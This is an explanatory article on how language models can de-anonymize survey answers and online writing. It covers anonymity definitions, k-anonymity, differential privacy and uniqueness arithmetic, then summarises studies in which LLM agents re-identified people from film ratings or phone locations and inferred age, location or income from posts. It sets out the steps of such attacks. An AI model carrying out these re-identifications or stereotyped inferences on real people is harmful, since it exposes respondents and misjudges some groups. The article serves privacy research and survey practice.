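# Language models as tools for de-anonymizing surveys and text

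## What anonymity means and how it can fail

De-anonymization, or re-identification, means linking an unnamed record or piece of writing to the person it came from. Census offices, pollsters and medical researchers have guarded against it for decades because they publish data about people they promised not to expose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a new problem because they can work directly from ordinary prose. A model can often estimate a writer's age, city or occupation from a few survey answers or a page of text, and models with web search have sometimes named the writer. How much a promise of anonymity still protects people depends on how reliably models can do this, and to whom.

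### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous

A survey answer is anonymous when nobody, including the people who collected it, can tell who gave it. Suppose a university asks its students about drug use through one public web link, with no login. The answers are anonymous only if the software also keeps no record of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Brandeis University's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* states this condition for Brandeis researchers.

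An answer is confidential when the collector can tell who gave it but promises not to reveal that person's identity. If an interviewer questions students face to face, the survey is confidential rather than anonymous, even if she writes down no names, because she has met the people who answered.

Pseudonymous answers carry a consistent made-up name or code instead of the person's real name. A study that interviews the same students every year might file each student's answers under a code and lock the list matching codes to names in a separate cabinet. Such a study is also confidential, since whoever holds the list can identify the students. A forum username is a pseudonym too, but the writer chooses it, and there may be no list linking it to a real name.

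Researchers often promise anonymity when they can only offer confidentiality, usually because they think that leaving out names is enough. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* gives the example of an online survey of the college's professors. If a department has only one Asian-American woman aged 50 to 55, anyone who downloads the data can pick out her answers, whatever the invitation told her. Saint Mary's University of Minnesota's *Best practices for anonymous survey research* (2025) quotes the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, under which data are anonymous only if nobody can "readily" ascertain identities from them. It adds that researchers cannot guarantee complete anonymity online. How much protection the Common Rule's standard gives depends on what counts as "readily", and so on the tools people have.

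### Identifiers and outside information

A direct identifier is a field that identifies a person on its own, such as a name, an e-mail address or an account handle. A quasi-identifier, such as age, region or job, doesn't identify anyone alone but narrows down who the person could be when combined with others. Brandeis University gives the example of a survey of 400 students that recorded religion, sex, year of study and major, and included only one Christian female freshman in philosophy. Those four facts together identify her, though none of them is unusual.

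To name a person who is unique in a table, an attacker needs auxiliary data, meaning outside information that links the same quasi-identifiers to an identity, such as a class list, a professional profile or a classmate's memory. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives the classic demonstration. Sweeney bought a city's voter list for twenty dollars. It contained names, addresses, postal codes, birth dates and sex, and the last three also appeared in medical records without names that an insurance body had given to researchers and sold to industry.

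Data publishers cannot know what auxiliary data exist now or will exist later. For that reason NIST, the US standards institute, recommended in its 2023 guidance on government datasets that agencies use the term "de-identification" instead of "anonymization", which suggests a process nobody can reverse.

Free text is even harder to anonymize. A publisher can check the columns of a table one by one and decide which are risky, but an open comment such as "it got worse after I moved from the Leeds office to run the night shift" contains a place, a career move and a job without labeling any of them. NIST notes that finding such clues takes knowledge of the subject, and warns that methods from the 1980s and 1990s for cleaning narratives may no longer protect people now that good search engines and social media exist.

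### Learning a fact and learning a name

People can lose privacy in two ways, and the evidence on language models differs considerably between them. Attribute inference is working out a fact about the writer that the text does not state, such as age or city. Re-identification is working out which person or account the text belongs to. Correctly inferring that a writer lives in Chicago, for example, does not by itself identify the writer.

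Identifying a person and inferring their attributes can each lead to the other. If a model infers a writer's city, age and occupation, these are quasi-identifiers, just as if the writer had entered them on a form. Once a record is linked to a name, everything else in it becomes a fact about a known person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about search histories, where linking a log to a named person makes old queries about illness, debt or a family crisis part of that person's biography.

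Someone can make inferences about a known person without any anonymous data. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of a house that sold for £500,000. Sale prices are public in Britain and house prices correlate with income, so a stranger can guess that the owner earns around £100,000. The ICO treats the guess as personal data even if it is wrong.

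### The steps of a re-identification

Detectives and software identify anonymous people in much the same way. They collect clues, narrow the candidates, check the best one, and then decide whether to name someone or abstain. According to Ko and colleagues, this used to require expertise in the subject, algorithms tailored to the dataset, and laborious checking by hand. In the best-known case, from 2008, two researchers took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched them to public profiles on a film website. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system modelled on that attack, with language models replacing its parts.

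Collecting clues was easy in the Netflix case because the data were already a table of titles, scores and dates. With prose, an investigator had to read a person's posts and take notes. Language models now do this. Lermen and colleagues had one discard the generic comments in a user's history and condense the rest into a short profile of jobs, places, interests and habits.

The 2008 researchers had to devise a similarity formula for film ratings to narrow the candidates, giving a shared obscure film more weight than a shared hit. A new kind of data would have needed a new formula. Systems built on language models use the same procedure for films, careers or hobbies. They turn each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieve the profiles with the nearest embeddings from thousands or millions. When there is no set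 of profiles to search, an agent (a language model that can use tools such as web search over many steps) can look for candidates itself.

Checking whether a match was correct used to be the step that relied most on people. The Netflix method returned the single closest record, and a person had to do any further checking by weighing which details fit and which did not. A language model can now compare each candidate on a shortlist with the profile and reject one whose career dates contradict it.

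The attacker then decides whether to answer or abstain. The older attack made no guess if the similarity score fell below a threshold. Language models can give each proposed match a confidence score, or compare matches in pairs and rank them by plausibility. Lermen and colleagues added this step because raw similarity was a poor guide to whether a match was right.

### Counting successes and errors

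The significance of a successful attack depends on the length of the candidate list, which is the set of people the attacker searches. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and almost never with ten thousand. For a staff survey, the list is the staff directory, perhaps 200 names. When there is no such list, as with an unsigned essay that almost anyone could have written, the setting is called open-world.

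Precision is the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. The base rate is the share of the people examined who have a true match. An attacker can usually trade recall for higher precision by abstaining in doubtful cases, so studies often report the two together, for example as recall at 90% precision.

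The counts below are invented. The same attacker examines 1,000 unsigned survey answers in three situations, which differ only in how many of the writers are on the attacker's list of candidates. When the writer is on the list, the attacker names the right person 40% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When the writer is not on the list, the attacker still names someone 5% of the time, always wrongly.

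| | All writers on the list | Half on the list | One in ten on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers with a true match | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly named | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Wrongly named, true match on the list | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Wrongly named, no match on the list | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| Attacker abstains | 550 | 750 | 910 |
| Recall | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 89% | 80% | 44% |

Nothing about the attacker's skill changes from left to right, yet precision halves. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall, *W* the rate of wrong names among people who have a match and *F* the rate of names given to people who have none, then

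precision = *bR* / (*bR* + *bW* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

As *b* shrinks, the last term dominates unless *F* is very small. Lermen and colleagues set the base rate at 100% in most of their experiments, which they call a best case for the attacker, and vary it in a separate analysis. A staff survey comes close to that best case because the candidate list is short and includes every respondent, while an open web poll is near the worst case for the attacker.

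Precision also matters to regulators and to people who are wrongly identified. The ICO does not consider the mere possibility of an educated guess a data protection risk, even if the guess is right. There must be some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. In the right-hand column, 50 of the 90 people named did not give the answers attributed to them.

### Two formal protections

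Statisticians and computer scientists have tried to replace judgment about identifiers with guarantees. A table satisfies *k*-anonymity if each record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least *k* − 1 others, so anyone matching on those fields finds at least *k* equally good candidates. Sweeney illustrates the definition with a table of eleven patients and *k* = 2. The table gives only birth years and masks the last digit of the postal code, and every combination of race, birth year, sex and area in the table occurs at least twice.

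Her table also shows a gap in the protection. Two of the records describe Black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both list hypertension. Anyone who knows that a woman of that description is in the table learns her diagnosis without learning which row is hers. Later refinements require some variety in the sensitive values within each group. The method also assumes that the data holder can tell which fields appear in outside sources, a weakness that is harder to repair. Sweeney acknowledges that people become easier to identify than the value of *k* suggests if the holder misjudges this. The assumption is hard to defend for a page of prose, where any phrase might match something online.

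Differential privacy requires that published results barely change if one person is removed from the data, and organizations usually achieve this by adding random noise. For example, if a firm reports that 37 of its 120 staff have experienced harassment, a manager who knows the other 119 answers can work out the last by subtraction. If the firm adds a random number first and reports 35 or 40, the manager cannot be sure. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Removing one person may change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Privacy losses from separate releases can be added up, so releases at ε = 1 and ε = 1.5 have a combined loss of at most 2.5 for each person. K-anonymity has no comparable way to total losses. Adding noise makes results less accurate, and NIST warns in its 2025 guidance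 that small groups stand out and may need more noise.

Lermen and colleagues argue that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and do not account for attacks like theirs. The criticism fits k-anonymity better, because differential privacy's guarantee does not depend on what attackers know or which tools they use. But differential privacy suits counts and averages, while the material at risk here is interviews, comments and posts, which people publish word for word.

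### Practical obscurity

Most people who write under a pseudonym or answer an open survey question have neither guarantee. They have instead been protected by practical obscurity, meaning that identifying them was difficult but not impossible. Official statistics once relied on it too. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* (2026), Lin and Slavković observe that early confidentiality rules worked partly because data systems were slow and fragmented and computation was expensive.

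Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users online no longer have this protection. They write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, but their agent cost between one and four dollars a profile for work that could take a person hours. If they are right, the people most affected are those nobody would previously have paid to find. An employee who complained about her manager in a comment box, for example, was safe because no one would spend a week identifying her.

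The argument that language models make de-anonymization cheaper is stronger than the claim that obscurity has ended. Many of the test profiles came from people who had openly linked their accounts to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues concede that such people may reveal more than someone who wants to stay hidden. Cheaper searching also does little to identify a survey respondent who only ticked five boxes, unless those answers alone single her out.

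Rules already consider the cost of identifying people when defining anonymity. The ICO tells organizations to consider the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone, and to take a method more seriously as it becomes more feasible and cheaper. It suggests considering a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and who may bring in specialist knowledge or equipment if the data are valuable enough. The ICO includes generative AI chatbots among the sources this person may use. Under this test, a dataset can stop being anonymous years after release even if its records stay the same. The June 2026 revision of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's code, in AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics*, similarly requires members to consider what readily available AI can do before they disclose information about participants.

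## What a few demographic answers reveal

Questionnaires that omit names usually still ask about age, sex, region, education and work. Statisticians were estimating how many people share a given combination of answers long before language models existed, and their methods still set the limit on what anyone can learn from a few such answers.

### Counting the people who fit

Take an invented profession with 5,000 members and a survey that asks them five questions. One respondent works in a country with 4% of the members, belongs to a gender that makes up 30% of them, and falls in a five-year age band that holds 15%. She shares her years in the job with 20% of members and her subfield with 10%. Assume for now that the answers are independent, meaning that knowing one of them does not help to predict another. The share of the profession that fits all five is then the product:

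0.04 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.000036

Multiplying 0.000036 by 5,000 gives 0.18. Since the respondent herself fits, this is about the average number of other members with the same answers. The probability that none of the other 4,999 has them is (1 − 0.000036)^4,999, or about 84%, so she is probably the only one.

Privacy researchers often do the same calculation in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so narrowing 5,000 people down to one takes log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits. An answer that a fraction *s* of people would give provides log₂(1/*s*) bits.

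| Answer | Share of the profession | Bits | Members who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 4% | 4.64 | 200 |
| Gender | 30% | 1.74 | 60 |
| Age band | 15% | 2.74 | 9 |
| Years in the job | 20% | 2.32 | 1.8 |
| Subfield | 10% | 3.32 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.0036% | 14.76 | 0.18 |

The five answers supply about 14.8 bits of information, 2.5 more than needed to identify the respondent. A common answer supplies less information than a rare one. If 40% of the profession worked in her country, that answer would supply 1.3 bits instead of 4.6, and on average 1.8 other members would match her on all five answers. The same five questions can therefore identify a few respondents while leaving most anonymous.

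Real answers are rarely independent. Age and years in the job, for example, are correlated. Suppose the respondent is 57 and has done the job for thirty years, and that 60% of her age band have been in it that long, against 20% of the whole profession. The average number of other people who match her answers is then 0.54, three times the figure under independence, and the probability that she is the only match falls to 58%. If she is 57 and joined last year, like perhaps 2% of her age band, the average drops to 0.018 and she is almost certainly the only match. Multiplying the shares as if they were independent overstates the exposure of people with typical careers and understates it for people with unusual ones.

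Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives a real example from a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A man born in 1954 stood out there, although his birth year was ordinary for Illinois. She concluded that knowing how common each trait is generally doesn't tell you how rare the combination is, so you have to count the combination itself in the whole population.

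### Counts of the American population

Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate that ZIP code, gender and full date of birth were likely to single out 216 million of the 248 million people in the United States, or 87%. The share was 53% when she replaced ZIP code with town, and 18% when she replaced it with county.

Of birth date, gender and ZIP code, birth date narrows down a person's identity the most. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes. Two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, more than six for each voter. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that the three facts together carry 29.7 bits of information, while singling out one American takes between 28 and 29. Cook acknowledges that the calculation assumes independence in several places.

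The 87% figure has not held up well. Golle (2006) repeated the count in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63.3% for 2000, which are safer figures to quote. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of the earlier method, though he suspected that the 1990 ZIP code tables were too coarse, since they grouped ages in five-year intervals. His own method assumes that births fall evenly over the year. A person who shares gender, ZIP code and birth year with *n* − 1 others then has a probability of (364/365)^(*n* − 1) of being the only one with that birthday. This is the formula from the invented profession, with 1/365 as the share.

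Surveys seldom ask for a full date of birth, and this affects the risk of identification far more than the difference between the 87% and 63% estimates. Golle found that gender, ZIP code and year of birth singled out 0.2% of Americans, and that adding the month of birth raised this to 4.2%. The median person under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same gender, ZIP code and birth year, or about 3,000 with the county instead of the ZIP code. The groups were largest in university towns. A 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code of College Station, Texas, shared her gender, ZIP code and birth year with 3,744 others. The respondent in the invented profession is exposed despite her vague answers because few people share her profession.

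Adding questions can make up for vague answers. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The abstract gives the figure for all Americans, but the calculation covers only that state. They fitted a statistical model to a 5% census sample, estimating how common each value was and how strongly each pair of attributes went together, so they did not have to treat linked answers, such as age and marital status, as independent.

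### Unique in the file, unique in the population

Statisticians who publish survey data commonly object to numbers like these because a respondent who is unique in the file may share her answers with many people outside it, and the file alone cannot show whether she does. If 500 of the profession's 5,000 members answer the invented survey, a respondent has a 98% chance of being unique in the file and an 84% chance of being unique in the profession. If the profession had 50,000 members and 500 responded, her chance of being unique in the file would still be 98%, but on average 1.8 other members would share her answers, and her chance of being unique in the profession would be only 17%.

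In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) measured the difference on a real survey. They were studying how identifiable respondents' records are when given to a language model that answers new questions in the respondents' place. For 1,000 respondents to a Pew Research Center survey, they counted how many were unique in the public file of 6,878 people, then used census data to estimate how many American adults shared each respondent's demographic answers.

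| Demographic fields | Median number of US adults with the same values | Unique in the file | Unique in the file with eight survey answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (region, sex, age group, education) | 1,509,304 | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| 7 (adds race, citizenship, place of birth) | 776,456 | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 (adds marital status, employment, income) | 21,211 | 46.6% | 99.5% |
| 15 (adds parenthood, city or country, three on religion) | not estimated | 94.5% | 100% |

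With ten fields, nearly half the respondents were unique in the file, but the median respondent shared all ten values with more than 21,000 adults in the country. For 13% of respondents, Wang and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 such adults, although some of these respondents appear rare because of gaps in the census sample.

The right-hand column shows that ordinary opinions work as quasi-identifiers too. Adding eight answers about matters such as the economy and savings to four broad demographic fields made nine in ten respondents unique. *Privacy and De-Identification in High-Dimensional Social Science Datasets*, an early conference poster by Solomon, Hill and colleagues, reported something similar for a sexual health survey of 10,866 people and 332 fields. When typed answers were excluded, 54.6% of participants were unique on at least one pair of answers. But 332 fields give almost 55,000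 pairs, so a participant who is unique on one of them may not be unique on the pair an attacker happens to know. Strangers have no public table linking names to views on the national economy, so the danger comes from someone who already knows the answers, such as a relative or a colleague who has heard the respondent give the same opinions.

Rocher and colleagues answered the objection about samples directly. Their example is an insurer that publishes 1,000 records out of 100,000 and argues, when an employer finds one that matches an employee, that it could belong to somebody else. They showed that the employer can estimate how likely that is from the published sample alone. If *p* is the share of people with a given set of values and *n* the size of the population, the probability that the record is unique is

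(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

and the probability that a match is correct is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*).

The probability of a correct match is higher than the probability of being unique, because an attacker who picks between two people with the same answers is still right half the time. In the invented profession, the formulas give a 92% chance of a correct match and an 84% chance of being unique. In practice, the difficulty is estimating *p* from a small sample, which their model is designed to do. They tested it on US census data, using 1% of the records to fit the model. When it gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique in the population, it was wrong 5.3% of the time.

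Sampling therefore protects respondents only to the extent that other people in the population share their answers. It protects the median Pew respondent whose record has ten fields well, but it does little to protect a member of a small profession.

### Finding the name

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that the lists an attacker can use to identify unique records are much less complete than privacy researchers assume. He examined the 1997 case in which Sweeney used the Cambridge voter list to pick out the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts, the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code. The list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people. Roughly a third of the adults were missing from it, and a man among them might have shared the governor's birth date and ZIP code. A later census counted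 174 men of his age in that ZIP code, and Barth-Jones calculated a 62% chance that none of the others had the same birthday. In his view, the match was certain only because the press had covered the governor's stay in hospital.

Rocher and colleagues recalculated the case and largely agreed about the voter list, estimating a 58% chance that the governor was unique. But they put the chance that the match was correct at 77%, and found that it would have risen to 99.8% if the hospital records had also included his number of children. Most surveys ask this kind of question, and the answer would have made up for the voters missing from the list.

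A test on people without press coverage supports the same conclusion. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney and her team searched voter rolls and other public records for 579 volunteers in a genetics project who had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. They named 241, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames and variants. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her laboratory, puts the share of correct names at 84% to 97%. Gaps in the lists lowered recall, since the team could not name most of the volunteers, but the gaps reduced precision far less than Barth-Jones's argument would suggest.

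Mistakes in the outside information matter as much as missing people. An attacker who looks up members of the invented profession may have to guess their ages from graduation dates. If she also accepts the neighboring age bands, 45% of members fit instead of 15%, and if she doubles the range of years in the job, 40% fit instead of 20%. With both changes, the answers supply about 12.2 bits, just under the 12.3 she needs. On average 1.08 other members match, and the chance that she has the right person falls from 92% to 61%.

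### What language models add

A language model can help identify a survey respondent by compiling an outside list of candidates, allowing for mistakes in the list and checking each candidate. But it cannot add information to the survey record, so if two members of a profession ticked the same five boxes, it needs outside information to tell them apart.

Ko and colleagues recreated the 2008 Netflix attack to test how well language model agents could identify users despite errors in the data. They drew 1,000 users at random from the released film ratings, three times, and kept each user's films, scores and dates under a code number. For each user, they made a fragment of two, four, six or eight films, of the kind an acquaintance might remember. They moved half the scores up or down by a star and shifted every date by up to three weeks. The attacker had to identify which of the 1,000 records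 the fragment came from. The agents received only general instructions in plain language and could write and run code but not search the web. For comparison, the researchers also ran the classical method from 2008, which needs its date tolerance set by hand.

| Films in the fragment | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
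| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With eight films there was almost no room for improvement, and the three methods finished within two points of one another. They differed more in the top row, where GPT-5 beat the classical method by about 20 points. Ko and colleagues examined the failures and found that Claude 4.5 often did not choose among several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 more consistently used weak evidence, such as which date was closer, to break ties. Claude 4.5's score for two films also varied by about 19 points either way, so the gap between the two models, both released in 2025, is uncertain. The more important result is that an agent could match a specially designed algorithm from a plain description of the task, because this removes the need for expertise.

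Two things limit what this result means for surveys. First, every fragment had exactly one true match among the 1,000 records, so the experiment did not measure how often an agent names someone when the right person is absent. Second, film ratings are unusually rich in identifying information. Choosing one record from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which two films with approximate dates often supply. Two demographic answers would almost never supply that much. In the invented profession, for example, gender and age band together supply 4.5 bits.

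Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from phone location data. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the attempt, and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. Commercial data brokers sell similar data as anonymous. The agents worked out where each phone was at night and during the working day, found the addresses, searched public directories and websites for people who lived or worked there, and looked for independent confirmation before naming anyone.

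The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, a precision of 95%. The researchers had checked the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified, so recall was 72%. The agents wrongly named one of the 16 people who had no usable trace online. In two of the cases they missed, they had found the right name but decided the evidence was too weak. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. Thees and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which a researcher tried something similar with car journeys and a telephone directory and named about 5% of 172 drivers.

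The Swiss result is a demonstration on a small convenience sample. All the traces came from one simulator, each case ran only once, and the agents could consult a national register of how many dwellings each building has, which not every country offers. Thees and colleagues also did not compare the agents with a human investigator or a simpler program, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since 2007 is due to language models and how much to more people being on the web. Most importantly for surveys, a home address comes very close to identifying a person. The address of a single-family house leaves a handful of candidates, whereas the region and age band in a typical survey leave thousands.

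Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language model can name a survey respondent from demographic answers alone. The closest test is another experiment by Ko and colleagues, in which agents matched rows between two invented ten-row tables, but the tables shared details such as refund frequency and shift times rather than demographic answers.

The result of such a test probably depends on the size of the group. In the invented profession, the attacker knows the respondent's country and so has 200 members to look up. At the price Thees and colleagues report, profiling all of them would cost about $450, though this is a rough guide because the work is different. Professional profiles often state the employer, the subfield and the length of a career, and a photograph or a graduation year helps with the other answers. If the profiles are complete and accurate, the earlier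 arithmetic gives a match that is right about nine times in ten, or about six times in ten if ages and career lengths are only approximate. Earlier attackers could have done the same by hand, but it would have taken them some weeks.

The same search would not identify the median Pew respondent, because more than 21,000 adults would still match the respondent's answers after the agent had profiled all of them. That changes if the respondent also writes in a comment box.

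## Inferring personal attributes from ordinary writing

An open comment can answer questions that the survey left out. Take an invented employee who replies to a question about new working hours:

> The early shift doesn't suit me. I have to cut through the ginnel for the first yellow tram, so I'm gone before our youngest is up. She's in Year 11 and breakfast was the only time she talked to me.

People use the word "ginnel", meaning a narrow passage between houses, mainly in Manchester, Lancashire and Yorkshire. Few places there have trams, and Manchester's are yellow. Year 11 is the school year in which pupils in England turn 16. The writer therefore probably lives in or near Manchester and has a daughter of 15 or 16 and at least one older child, which suggests an age between the early forties and the late fifties. A stranger abroad would have to look up the dialect word, the trams and the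 school year to work this out, but language models learn such facts in training and can often make the same guesses without looking anything up.

The word and the tram together make the city almost certain. The age is only a wide range, and it would be wrong if the writer were a grandmother raising the girl. Relationship status is the weakest guess. "Our youngest" suggests that the writer has a partner, but people in the north of England often say "our" when talking about relatives, so a single mother could write it too.

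### The Reddit experiment

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first broad test of whether language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. They collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They gave each person's comments, usually about a page or less, to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses at each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. The models are now outdated, but later studies still follow this design.

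Reddit does not record these facts, so the researchers read every profile, wrote down what they could infer, and rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the inference had been. They could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They could also see which forum each comment came from, which the models were not given. They kept the 1,066 answers with a certainty of at least 3.

GPT-4, the best of the nine models, agreed with the researchers on its first guess in 85.5% of cases and on one of its three guesses in 95.2%. The researchers had spent 112 hours on the profiles, at an estimated labor cost of $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes, with eight requests running at once, and cost about $20, making it about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The experiment could not show that GPT-4 was more accurate than the researchers, because their answers were used as the key.

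### Synthetic people and newer models

Staab and colleagues never released the profiles, because they contained private facts about real people. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 invented 300 people, giving each a value for the same eight attributes used in the real profiles. Language models then played these people in simulated Reddit threads and wrote 7,823 comments, under instructions not to state the attributes outright. A human reviewer checked which attributes the comments revealed, and the team kept 1,110 facts that matched the invented profiles. GPT-4 inferred these facts with 76% accuracy, about ten percentage points lower than on the real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues think one reason is that real people sometimes state their age or city.

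Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tried to raise the scores by dividing the work among four agents. In their system, AutoProfiler, one agent plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal facts and one resolves contradictions. A later version of the study includes GPT-5. The table gives the share of correct first guesses. In the first three columns, the model received all of a person's text at once.

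| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit profiles | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 with AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
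| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Models infer sex and place of birth well but income poorly in every column of the table. Few people mention their pay, and salaries vary widely for the same job title. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added less than five points on any attribute, while AutoProfiler added as much as 19.

That advantage may come partly from the scoring. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran both approaches on SynthPAI with GPT-4o and scored more leniently, for example by accepting the right region in place of the right city. It found no advantage for the agents, which scored 88.3% against 88.7% for the single request. On real Reddit histories the single request did clearly better. If this result holds, an attacker can do nearly as well by giving the text to an ordinary chatbot as by using an elaborate system.

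Du and colleagues also tested AutoProfiler on Twitter posts after masking names, places and numbers. Between 82% and 91% of the facts it inferred were right, depending on the model and on whether the writers were celebrities, academics or doctoral students. Another language model checked the facts about celebrities. Du and colleagues report that when models from before 2025 inferred the profiles, GPT-4 could tell from the profile which celebrity had written the posts 85% to 92% of the time.

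In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for facts about every person mentioned in court judgments and synthetic online posts, and it scored 91%. The score includes names and phone numbers that the text states outright, so it overstates the model's skill at inference. A survey comment can also expose people other than its writer, such as a manager the writer complains about. Nobody seems to have published scores on the eight attributes for the strongest models of late 2026.

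### Checking the accuracy figures

A model can score well by naming the largest group every time. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of people from their posts and was right 79% of the time, but 79% of the writers were white. It recognized nearly all the white writers and did about as well as chance on everyone else. If *a* is the accuracy and *m* the share of the commonest answer, the improvement over always giving that answer is

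(*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

which is zero in this case. Staab and colleagues' 85.5% comes without such a baseline. Their 67.8% for education would be an improvement of only about 20% if, say, 60% of the people had the same level of education.

The evidence that models can infer sex is much stronger. Staab and colleagues also gave GPT-4 tweets from 1,900 Twitter users, half of them women, with 100 tweets from each. It identified the sex of 1,715 users correctly, or 90%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best specialized program in a 2018 competition on similar data had reached 82%.

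A second difficulty is how guesses were scored. On Reddit, a guess counted as correct if it matched what the researchers had inferred from the same comments, so a stereotype shared by the researchers and the model would count as a success. Two researchers independently labeled about a quarter of the profiles and agreed on 222 of 246 answers, so their labels were consistent, though not necessarily accurate. SynthPAI has a true answer for each invented person, but GPT-4 also invented the people, and it may easily recognize a language model's idea of how a nurse or a student writes.

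Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could infer the age or sex of 208 real Reddit users who had declared it in a tag beside their username. They removed comments that gave the answer directly, and counted an age range as right if it contained the true age. GPT-4o got 92% of the answers right when it received all the remaining comments at once, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

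The text in all these tests contains more clues than ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, such as forums about particular cities. Even there, they were confident about only 1,066 of a possible 4,160 facts, or about one in four. The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful reader could already work out, and is little guide to the other three quarters. Khan and colleagues found that the posts their system cited for an inference typically made up about 3% of a user's history. A single survey comment may easily contain no such clue, whereas years of posts almost certainly contain some.

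### Who gets misread

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, outside the usual American and European samples. Participants donated their ChatGPT histories and stated their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves and had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from 2024, infer these attributes from the rest. They report weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each group and weights the groups by size. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, all well above what it would have scored by always naming the largest group. Part of the country score may reflect language, since many Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese.

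Accuracy differed widely between groups. The model mistook half of the women for men, and placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes that technical questions come from men, fluent English from Americans and interest in current topics from the young. *DAIQ* (2025) reports a similar bias when a question contains no demographic clues. Most models that guessed assumed the asker was a man, and nearly all assumed the asker lived in a city.

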